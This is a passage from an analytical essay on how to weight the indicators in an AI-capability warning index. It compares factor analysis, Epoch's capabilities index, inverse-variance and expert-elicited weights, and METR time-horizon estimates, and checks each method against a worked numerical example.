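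The current version has replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit. Epoch starts from wide, flat distributions for capability and difficulty and calculates which combinations of values are plausible given the scores. The fit allows scores to vary around their predicted values by an amount that differs between benchmarks and shrinks as the predicted score nears 0 or 100 per cent. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to qualify. Epoch reports the mean of each model's resulting capability distribution with a 90 per cent interval.

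Nobody assigns weights in the ECI. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the method estimates benchmark difficulties from overlapping results, and benchmarks that carry more signal count for more. A benchmark's influence on a model's score depends on its slope and its noise. But people still choose the benchmarks: Epoch looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and excludes any without a score between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, because they fit average scores rather than answers to individual questions. An index with five coding benchmarks and one biology test therefore leans towards coding under the ECI's method, much as it does under equal weights.

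### Whether one factor is enough

Most analyses of benchmark scores find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70 per cent, but up to three factors passed parallel analysis. Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), reviews earlier work that found three factors in one set of models, and a general factor plus a factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge in another.

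Part of this agreement comes from the shared upward trend, as it did for cyber tasks and biological assistance in the worked example. A principal component analysis of the example's eight quarters gives a first component with 93 per cent of the variance and nearly equal weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.25. An analyst who wants to know which indicators move together apart from the trend has to remove it first.

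Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied factor analysis to Artificial Analysis leaderboard scores for the 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against 1.79 for random data, and the second was 0.91, against 1.57. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on it. He then regressed each benchmark on release date and repeated the analysis on the residuals, which reduced the first factor's share to 59.6 per cent. But the uncertainty interval for that change runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33, so the size of the correction is very uncertain. Release date is also a proxy for real progress, which a warning index should keep.

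Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor has begun to weaken. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 of the models had scores on all five benchmarks in his main analysis. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance, and 77 per cent after he removed a linear time trend. He also compared models released close together, for which time should matter less. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77 per cent among those from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers moved away from a common recipe of larger models and more data.

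Each of those two groups contains seven models, which is very few for estimating correlations among five benchmarks. A fall could also come from benchmarks nearing their ceilings, because models' scores then bunch together, which weakens correlations. The paper's most dramatic figure, 64 per cent after September 2024, is based on four models. Parallel analysis did not confirm a second factor in any of the groups where Krakauer could run it, and he describes the second dimension as suggestive.

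He also reports that after removing the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24, and he reads this as specialisation masked by the general factor. Much of this negative correlation is an arithmetic effect of removing the component. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, as these do, the remainders after subtracting it must add up to about zero for each model. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their correlations then average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their sign. Competition maths and graduate science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and coding.

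*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, based on far more data. It uses answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. It compares six accounts of how the answers are related, using repeated samples of questions. The table shows how badly each account fits the observed correlations (RMSEA, lower is better) and how well it predicted answers held out of the fit. AUC is the probability of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one, so higher is better, and the last column is the average prediction error.

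| Structure | RMSEA | AUC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

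The last structure fits the correlations best but predicts new answers poorly, a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer the structure with a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors. They call the assumption of a single dimension untenable, but they also find that a strong general factor is real and stable. Every structure they tried underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related, so none of the six fully describes the data.

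Two of their results matter for alarms. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with a large gain (1.82 units) on the factor specific to an instruction-following test and a slight fall (0.22) in the general factor. A specific ability can therefore rise without a rise in general ability. The researchers also re-ranked the models by the general factor after adjusting for model size, developer and type of training. The two rankings correlated at 0.86 overall, but only one model in the top 1 per cent of the leaderboard stayed there after the adjustment. Alarms depend on the most capable models, where the ranking was least reliable. These were open models, many of them variants of a few originals, so the figures may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

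Zhu's own data show that a benchmark can fail to form a separate factor and still contain something the general index misses. He held back one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others, once using their average and once using three factors. For the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, the average explained 77 per cent of the variance in held-back scores and the three factors 81 per cent. The gain was similar for the other eight benchmarks. The improvement is small, and it reversed under prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well overall.

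A four-axis version of the ECI, published in 2026, scores people as well as models. Most people do well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can reproduce both orderings. The extended model gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark four loadings, which determine how much each ability counts. Judging by the benchmarks that load on them, the axes correspond roughly to abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a single-axis model did. The leading models had passed every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge, but were still behind individual experts on abstract reasoning.

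The comparison supports using several axes partly because it includes people, who differ from AI models much more than the models differ from one another. The data were also sparse, with only 6 per cent of the possible scores available. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes, so the researchers had to specify in advance that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each model probably improves on its predecessor. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

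None of these tests can identify a danger measured by only one benchmark as a separate factor, because a factor is something several indicators have in common. This matters for warning indices. In the three-indicator example above, 95 per cent of the variation in biology is unrelated to the general factor. Yet the second eigenvalue is only 0.91, less than random data would typically produce, so parallel analysis would find only one dimension.

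### When the dangerous signal departs from the rest

The main objection to factor weights is that they give little weight to an indicator that moves differently from the others, because a general factor measures what the indicators share. In a warning index, that indicator may matter most. If models suddenly became much better at helping people make pathogens while everything else improved at its usual pace, an index built on the general factor would hardly reflect the change.

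For the worked example, suppose a factor analysis gives weights of 0.35 to general benchmarks (A), 0.35 to cyber tasks (B), 0.05 to biological assistance (C) and 0.25 to the automation of AI research (D). An analyst could plausibly get similar weights from many models released at about the same time if general and cyber scores were closely correlated and biology scores were only weakly correlated with them. The index is 1.74 in the fifth quarter and 2.20 in the sixth, so the alarm comes one quarter earlier than under equal weights. Factor weights do not generally delay the alarm, and here they bring it forward because A and B rise first.

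They barely respond to C, however. Its jump in the eighth quarter adds only 0.08 to the index, compared with 0.40 under equal weights. On its own, C would have to reach 40 standard deviations to trigger the alarm. If C alone had kept rising after the fourth quarter, the index would have ended at 1.40, compared with 1.60 under equal weights.

Defenders of capability indices can reply that the indices are not meant for this. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain. For questions about a single domain, it publishes separate indices. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the maths and software versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimate each model's capability from that domain's benchmarks alone. The cyber version also uses cybersecurity benchmarks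 that are not in the general index, and Epoch AI will give a model a cyber score even if it has too few results for a general one.

The reply is a fair defence of Epoch, which does not present the ECI as a measure of danger, but it does not justify attaching a risk threshold to a general index. A general index can still warn of some things, such as a sudden change in the overall pace of progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling of that pace and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months. The method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations without one, so they recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation. On real data, they estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 from April 2024, just short of their cut-off of two.

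How much the objection matters depends on whether dangerous capabilities diverge from general capability, and the evidence is mixed. In the four-axis model, multiple-choice tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons fell on the same axis as general science questions. This suggests that hazardous knowledge rises with scientific knowledge, though the tests don't measure practical help in a laboratory. An index builder could use Zhu's method to check other cases by holding back each danger indicator, predicting it from the general factor, and giving it its own threshold if the prediction is poor. This check needs scores from many models on the same dangerous-capability benchmark, and it cannot distinguish real divergence from measurement noise.

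## Weights from measurement error

Factor analysis cannot separate measurement noise from an ability that only one indicator measures, because it uses only the correlations between indicators. An analyst can often estimate the noise directly, by running a test several times or by calculating how much the score would change with different questions. Inverse-variance weighting uses these estimates to give each indicator a weight proportional to one over the variance of its measurement error, so more precise indicators count for more. Medical researchers use the same rule to combine several trials of one drug.

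### The weights with the smallest error

Suppose k indicators measure the same quantity, θ. Indicator i equals θ + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance vᵢ. For any weights wᵢ that sum to 1, the index equals θ on average and has error variance Σ wᵢ²vᵢ.

The builder wants the weights that make this variance smallest. Moving a sliver of weight from indicator j to indicator i changes it in proportion to wᵢvᵢ − wⱼvⱼ. At the minimum no such move can help, so wᵢvᵢ must be the same for every indicator, which gives

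wᵢ = (1/vᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/vⱼ)

The index then has an error variance of 1/Σⱼ(1/vⱼ).

In the worked example, the inverse of the error variance is 4 for general benchmarks (A) and cyber tasks (B), and 1 for biological assistance (C) and the automation of AI research (D), which gives weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The index has an error variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 under equal weights. It rises from 1.82 in the fifth quarter to 2.28 in the sixth, which sets off the alarm one quarter earlier than under equal weights. As with the factor weights, the alarm comes earlier because A and B rise first, not because the index is more precise. C's jump in the eighth quarter adds only 0.16 to the index, and C would have to reach 20 standard deviations to set off the alarm alone.

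### Correlated errors and negative weights

Independent errors are a convenient assumption that often fails. If an analyst runs two coding benchmarks with the same agent software (the program that gives a model its tools), a fault in the software lowers both scores. Bates and Granger's weights for two forecasts allow for such correlation, and the version for any number of indicators is

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

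Here Σ is the matrix of error variances and covariances, Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and 1 is a column of ones. The denominator only rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the errors are uncorrelated, the formula gives inverse-variance weights.

The formula has the advantage of giving less weight to indicators that duplicate one another. If every indicator in the index with five coding benchmarks and one biology test has an error variance of 1, inverse-variance weighting gives each a sixth of the weight, regardless of overlap. If the coding benchmarks' errors also correlate at 0.9 with one another, the full formula gives biology 0.48 and each coding benchmark about 0.10. The builder no longer has to decide by hand whether the five benchmarks form one category.

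The same formula can produce negative weights. The table shows the weights for two indicators with the same error variances as A and C (0.25 and 1) at different correlations between their errors.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the precise indicator | Weight on the noisy indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 |

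The noisy indicator's weight turns negative once the correlation between the two errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, here 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, the noisy indicator's error tends to be 1.6 times the precise indicator's error, in the same direction. If the noisy indicator reads higher, both readings are therefore probably too high, so the formula puts the index below the precise reading. For example, a precise reading of 2 and a noisy reading of 3 give an index of 1.67.

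Giving the noisier indicator a negative weight can be good practice when both indicators measure one quantity, but it could be disastrous in a warning index. Suppose the noisier indicator measures biological assistance and has a weight of −1/3, while the other has a weight of 4/3. If biological assistance jumps from 3 to 6 and the other indicator stays at 2, the index falls from 1.67 to 0.67. With a threshold of 1.5, the index would trigger an alarm before the jump but not after it.

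A builder can forbid negative weights, which in this case gives the noisy indicator a weight of zero, or ignore the covariances and go back to inverse-variance weights. Ignoring the covariances is often sensible because the weights depend heavily on the correlation, as the table shows, and estimating the correlation requires a record of past errors, which in turn requires knowing the true values. Errors in estimated weights are also why "optimal" combinations of forecasts are often less accurate than simple averages.

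### One quantity or several

The derivation holds only if all the indicators measure the same quantity, θ, and differ only in noise. Otherwise, there is no θ for the index to estimate. A small error variance on a cyber test means that analysts know cyber ability well, but it has no bearing on how much cyber ability matters compared with the ability to help make a pathogen.

The premise also assumes that all the indicators share the same scale. If an indicator instead moves by aᵢ when θ moves by 1, the best weights are proportional to aᵢ/vᵢ. The weights for estimating a general factor have the same form.

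Cochran's Q is a standard test of whether indicators agree. It squares the gap between each reading and the inverse-variance average, divides by that indicator's error variance, and adds up the results. If four indicators measure the same quantity, Q should be about 3, and it exceeds 7.8 only one time in twenty. In the sixth quarter of the worked example, Q is 4.7, so the readings pass. B is at 2.8 and C is at 0.6, but C's error is so large that it could explain most of the gap.

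Over the first seven quarters, C averages 1.26 below A. If errors are independent from one quarter to the next, the standard error of that average gap is 0.42, so the gap is three standard errors. A builder who checked the readings only one quarter at a time would keep an assumption that the pooled readings contradict.

Random-effects meta-analysis relaxes the premise. Trials of one drug often differ by more than chance would explain, perhaps because the patients differed, so the method assumes that each trial has its own true effect, scattered around a common average with variance τ². In an index, this assumption makes each weight proportional to 1/(vᵢ + τ²). The added term is the same for every indicator, so it narrows the differences between weights, as the table shows for the worked example.

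| Between-indicator variance τ² | Weight on A and B, each | Weight on C and D, each | Index in Q6 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.28 | Q6 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 2.14 | Q6 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.98 | Q7 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 1.86 | Q7 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.80 | Q7 |

The usual estimate of τ² from the sixth quarter's readings is about 0.26, which does not change the timing of the alarm. But four indicators are too few to estimate τ² well, and a true value of 1 would delay the alarm by a quarter. Random effects are also not much better suited to separate dangers than the original formula, because they still treat the indicators as scattered around one common level. A real surge in biological assistance therefore counts as scatter.

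### Noise and movement

Inverse-variance weighting is easily confused with dividing each indicator by its own volatility. The Conference Board, an American business research group, uses the latter method in its Leading Economic Index, which combines ten series, such as stock prices and factory workers' hours, to anticipate recessions. Each month it calculates the change in each series, divides it by the standard deviation of that series' past monthly changes, and adds up the results. Without this scaling, large swings in stock prices would obscure the much smaller changes in working hours.

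This makes sense for series that go up and down with the business cycle. However, the standard deviation of the changes combines measurement error with real movement, so both lower a series' weight. In the worked example, A rises by exactly 0.4 every quarter, so its changes have a standard deviation of zero and the formula breaks down. Without A, the first seven quarters give weights of 0.51 for B, 0.37 for C and 0.12 for D. Adding the eighth quarter, when C jumps from 1.0 to 2.6, cuts C's weight to 0.13, even though its measurement error is unchanged. C loses weight because of the kind of sudden rise that a warning index exists to detect.

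Inverse-variance weights avoid this flaw if the builder estimates the measurement error separately, for example from repeated tests. Estimating it from how much the series moves produces volatility weights again.

### How much information a benchmark carries

The Epoch Capabilities Index effectively uses a form of inverse-variance weighting. Building such an index requires converting the error in a benchmark score into an error in estimated capability, and the conversion factor depends on how well the model scores on the benchmark.

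Epoch AI assumes that scores on a benchmark scatter around the expected score, μ, with a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ is the noise at an expected score of 50 per cent. Under its IRT model, a one-point rise in capability raises the expected score by αμ(1 − μ), where α is the benchmark's slope. Dividing the scatter by this rate gives the typical error in ECI points:

error in capability ≈ 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

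One over the square of this error is the benchmark's pull on the model's score:

information ≈ α²μ(1 − μ) / (4σ²)

The approximation treats the benchmark's slope and difficulty as known and works best when scores are not close to 0 or 100 per cent. The factor μ(1 − μ) is 0.25 at a score of 50 per cent, 0.09 at 90 per cent and about 0.01 at 99 per cent. A benchmark therefore provides the most information about a model that scores 50 per cent and almost none about one that scores close to 100 per cent.

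A benchmark's weight depends on the square of its slope. If ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and WeirdML (slope 0.08) are equally noisy, ARC-AGI has about seven times the weight in the score of a model whose capability matches their shared difficulty. A calculation from Epoch's formula shows that this advantage disappears as models improve.

| Model's ECI | Expected score, ARC-AGI | Expected score, WeirdML | ARC-AGI's pull as a multiple of WeirdML's |
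|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 48% | 49% | 6.9 |
| 150 | 72% | 59% | 5.7 |
| 160 | 96% | 76% | 1.6 |
| 170 | 99% | 88% | 0.4 |

The assumption of equal noise affects the weights as much as the slopes do. If ARC-AGI's σ were 2.6 times WeirdML's, the two benchmarks would have equal weight at their midpoint.

This arrangement is useful for tracking progress because a benchmark loses influence as models saturate it, and harder benchmarks take over without anyone having to retire the old one. Epoch's rule that a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent has a similar effect. A benchmark at either end of that range still has 36 per cent of its maximum influence, so every model in the index has at least four informative benchmarks.

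For a warning index, the drawback is at low scores. Epoch AI describes harder benchmarks as more informative about general capability, but by this formula that holds only once a model can do a fair part of them. At a score of 2 per cent, a benchmark has 8 per cent of its greatest pull. Suppose a very hard test of a dangerous skill has ARC-AGI's slope and a σ of 0.1. A rise from 2 to 6 per cent corresponds to a gain of about 5 ECI points, which is less than the typical error of about 7 points at a score of 2 per cent. The index should therefore barely react, which is correct for measuring general capability. But a warning index may be meant to detect a model's first few successes at a dangerous task, and only weights chosen for that purpose would pick them up.

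Published error estimates can also mislead an index builder who uses them to calculate inverse-variance weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 anchor Epoch's scale, so those two models have zero uncertainty on it, and the intervals for all other models describe their position relative to these two. Calculating a weight for GPT-5 from its interval would mean dividing by zero.

### METR's intervals at the frontier

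METR's time horizon is a harder test of the scheme because it is one of the most closely watched signals of AI progress and also one of the noisiest. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success.

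To locate that crossing, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left METR with little basis for an upper limit. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long a person would need to complete them. Cotra does not take the specific number literally.

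METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, at no less than 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This was past the limit of METR's task suite, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

To turn this into a weight, we can measure the interval in doublings. The range from 8.5 to 55 hours spans 2.7 doublings, which implies a standard error of about 0.69 doublings. When Epoch launched the ECI, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points, so the error is about 3.4 points. If a builder combines this reading with a general capability score that has a standard error of 2 points, the general score gets a weight of 0.75 and the time horizon gets only 0.25, even though the time horizon is the measure that directly tests whether a model can finish a long job on its own.

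A falling weight can lower an index while all its indicators rise. Suppose the time horizon is 2.8 standard deviations above baseline and a second indicator is 1.0 above, each with an error variance of 0.25, so the weights are equal and the index is 1.9. A quarter later the time horizon has risen to 3.4 and the other indicator to 1.2, but METR's suite has saturated and the time horizon's error variance is now 1. Its weight drops to 0.2 and the index falls to 1.64. With the old weights, the index would have reached 2.3 and passed a threshold of 2.0.

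One problem is that the formula uses a single number for error in both directions. For Mythos Preview, the uncertainty is mostly about how far above 16 hours the true figure lies. If the alarm threshold is 8 hours, there is little doubt that a model whose interval starts at 8.5 hours has passed it. Comparing the lower end of the interval with the threshold would trigger the alarm, but weighting by the interval's width would discount the evidence.

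The published interval does not capture all of the error. The Mythos interval is proportionally narrower than the Opus 4.6 interval, so inverse-variance weights would give the Mythos reading nearly twice the weight, even though it falls in the range METR calls unreliable.

A builder who calculated the error from METR's repeated runs would do worse. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task six times therefore gives much less information than trying six different tasks. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third, the error variance of its success rate is about 4.3 times what it would be if the runs were independent. Treating them as independent would inflate the time horizon's weight relative to the other indicators by the same factor. METR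 (2026) describes the intervals for its trend as covering an entirely new set of tasks, which is the right standard if the builder cares about ability beyond this suite.

METR's method also treats the human completion times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in those times and found that the intervals for individual models widened by 14 per cent, which would cut an inverse-variance weight by about 23 per cent. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. METR's data are thus better evidence for the pace of progress than for whether a model has reached a particular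 number of hours, which is what an alarm usually depends on. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the estimated date a model reaches a threshold by nearly five months.

Some analysts now avoid the saturated suite by inferring time horizons from capability indices. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the commentator Ramez Naam, cites an estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, derived this estimate from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which adds unpublished benchmarks. Such an estimate adds little to an index that already includes the ECI, because any error in measuring general capability carries over into the inferred horizon. When errors are this closely correlated, the formula for optimal weights can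 easily produce a negative weight.

Naam also argues that the inferred horizons are far too long. By his calculation from company data, AI models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI at the same success rate are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to each task, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam's OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustments. But if even part of the gap is real, inverse-variance weighting would not correct it, because the weights depend only on scatter, not on bias. An indicator that is ten times too high but has little scatter would still get a large weight.

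Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR expanded its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, which should help set an upper bound on the strongest models' abilities. It also added tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

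Models that keep improving at software tasks while failing at research judgement are showing at least two abilities, so the premise that all indicators measure a single quantity looks weak within AI research as well as across separate dangers. A computer can cheaply mark a coding task thousands of times, while an expert has to read an evaluation design, so the judgement tasks will usually have fewer results and larger errors. Inverse-variance weights would therefore favour the coding tasks, and the index would warn of automated AI research while models still lacked the judgement to direct it.

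## Weights assigned by experts

Weights computed from correlations or measurement error don't reflect how bad each danger would be. A builder who wants to give biological assistance more weight than it would get from its noisy scores has to ask experts in the subject. The same expert can give different weights depending on how the builder asks.

### Dividing 100 points

The simplest way to get weights from an expert is to have her divide 100 points among the indicators. In the worked example, suppose she gives 20 points to general benchmarks (A), 30 to cyber tasks (B), 30 to biological assistance (C) and 20 to the automation of AI research (D). The weights are then 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The index reaches 1.78 in the sixth quarter and 2.18 in the seventh, so the alarm comes in the same quarter as under equal weights. C would have to reach 6.7 standard deviations to set off the alarm on its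 own, compared with 8 under equal weights.

Experts can assign weights directly in minutes. Aalto University's *Web-HIPRE Help* describes software in which the user types in the weights or moves a slider, then clicks a button to rescale them to sum to 1. But people tend to choose multiples of 5 or 10, so small differences between weights mean little.

### Comparing indicators in pairs

In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, an expert compares two indicators at a time and states how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. With n indicators, she makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The reciprocals of her answers fill in the rest of the comparison table, as Business Today's *Converting ratings into importance weights* explains.

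An expert might judge biological assistance to be twice as important as cyber tasks and four times as important as automating research, and cyber tasks to be three times as important as automating research.

| | Biology | Cyber | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Research | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the entries in each row, takes the cube root (because there are three indicators) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives 0.56 for biology, 0.32 for cyber and 0.12 for research.

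Her answers are slightly inconsistent. She rated biology twice as important as cyber and cyber three times as important as research, which implies that biology is six times as important as research, but she said four. Saaty's consistency check measures this inconsistency. The largest eigenvalue of the table, λ, equals the number of indicators, n, when the answers agree perfectly and exceeds n otherwise. The analyst calculates (λ − n)/(n − 1) and divides it by the average value for tables filled in at random, which is 0.58 for three indicators. Here λ is 3.018, so the ratio is about 0.016, well within the 0.10 that Saaty's rule of thumb allows.

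The check is lenient. If the expert had said that biology was only twice as important as research, the ratio would have been 0.12 and the analyst would have asked her to reconsider. But any whole number from 3 to 9 passes, and those answers give biology weights from 0.53 to 0.64. The check also tests only consistency, so an expert whose judgments are wrong can still pass it.

Experts would have to make 6 comparisons to cover every pair of four indicators, but 2,080 to cover every pair of 65, so builders of large indices group the indicators and ask experts to compare them only within groups.

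### Importance and range

The index needs rates of exchange between indicators, but both methods collect judgments of importance. An expert who says that biology matters twice as much as cyber has not said how large a rise in one would offset a given fall in the other. Parnell and Trainor (2009) point out that a weight should depend on both an indicator's importance and the range over which it varies, and that many analysts consider only importance.

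Suppose the only biology test in an index is so easy that every recent model scores between 90 and 100 per cent. An expert asked how important biological weapons are will give the indicator a large weight. The weight should instead reflect how much more worried she would be if the score rose from 90 to 100, and she would probably say hardly at all.

In swing weighting, an interviewer sets a low and a high level for each indicator and describes both concretely. For example, the low level might be a model that cannot help a beginner with a laboratory procedure, and the high level a model that can guide the beginner through it. The interviewer asks the expert to imagine every indicator at its low level and choose the one whose rise to the high level would be most alarming. The expert gives that rise, or swing, 100 points and scores the others relative to it.

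The ranges in the table start at the baseline and extend to 4 standard deviations for A and B and to 2 for C and D. The expert gives the biology swing 100 points.

| Indicator | Range | Points for the full swing | Points per standard deviation | Weight | Weight without dividing by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general benchmarks | 4 | 40 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| B: cyber tasks | 4 | 80 | 20 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
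| C: biological assistance | 2 | 100 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| D: automation of AI research | 2 | 60 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The index adds up indicators measured in standard deviations, so the builder has to divide each indicator's points by its range before rescaling them. With these weights, the index is 1.78 in the seventh quarter and the alarm comes in the eighth. If the builder forgets to divide, the index is 2.06 in the seventh quarter and the alarm comes that quarter, even though the expert's answers are the same.

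Swing weighting reduces the error but may not remove it, because people often adjust their weights too little when a range changes. One remedy is to fix the ends of each range at absolute levels of ability, so that new data don't change the range and experts don't have to revise their answers.

Wolny (2025) scored eight weighting methods, including the analytic hierarchy process, swing weighting and principal component analysis, on seven criteria such as transparency and stability. None was best on every criterion, so the choice may depend on which criteria matter most to the index's builder. Because the scores were qualitative judgements, they can guide trade-offs between methods but don't test which weights work best.

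### Averaging several experts

Most builders consult more than one expert, and the simplest way to combine the experts' weights is to average them. Suppose one expert gives A, B, C and D weights of 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the expert weights from the worked example. The alarm comes in the sixth quarter under the first expert's weights, in the eighth under the second's, and in the seventh under the average. Publishing only the average hides the half-year disagreement, so it would be better to publish the alarm date under each expert's weights as well.

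Averaging experts' pairwise importance ratios requires a geometric mean. If one expert rates biology four times as important as cyber and another rates cyber four times as important as biology, the arithmetic mean is about 2.1 for both biology over cyber and cyber over biology, so each indicator appears about twice as important as the other. The geometric mean of 4 and ¼ is 1, so the two indicators come out equally important.

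### Weighting experts by their record

A simple average gives every expert the same weight. In the 1980s, the risk analyst Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers the analyst knows or will soon know. In this method, which Cooke called the classical model, experts typically give a median for each quantity and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

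The analyst then scores each expert on two measures. Statistical accuracy is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the expert's if their stated probabilities were right. For example, if seven of ten true values fall outside the expert's 90 per cent ranges, the score is about 9 in a million. Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

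If three experts have accuracies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0001 and information scores of 0.5, 2 and 3, the products of their two scores are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.0003. The third expert, who is very confident and usually wrong, drops out, and the other two get weights of one third and two thirds.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the model on 33 studies that governments and other organisations had commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. When Colson and Cooke used the same questions to set and test the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. That comparison favours performance weights, so they also split each study's questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them.

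When 80 per cent of the questions were used to set the weights and the rest to test them, performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be 0.001. The ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score averaged 1.44 and ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 across studies. The average was 3.36 when the same questions were used both to set the weights and to test them.

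Performance weighting's advantage came entirely from its more informative ranges. On the test questions, performance-weighted panels gave ranges about twice as informative as those of equally weighted panels, but their statistical accuracy was only about 75 per cent as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, because accuracy typically varies by a factor of 10,000 within a panel of five experts. An index builder who worries more about overconfidence than about vagueness might still prefer equal weights.

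Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen, who first raised the problem in 2008, left out one question at a time and predicted it from the rest. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not a statistically significant advantage. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

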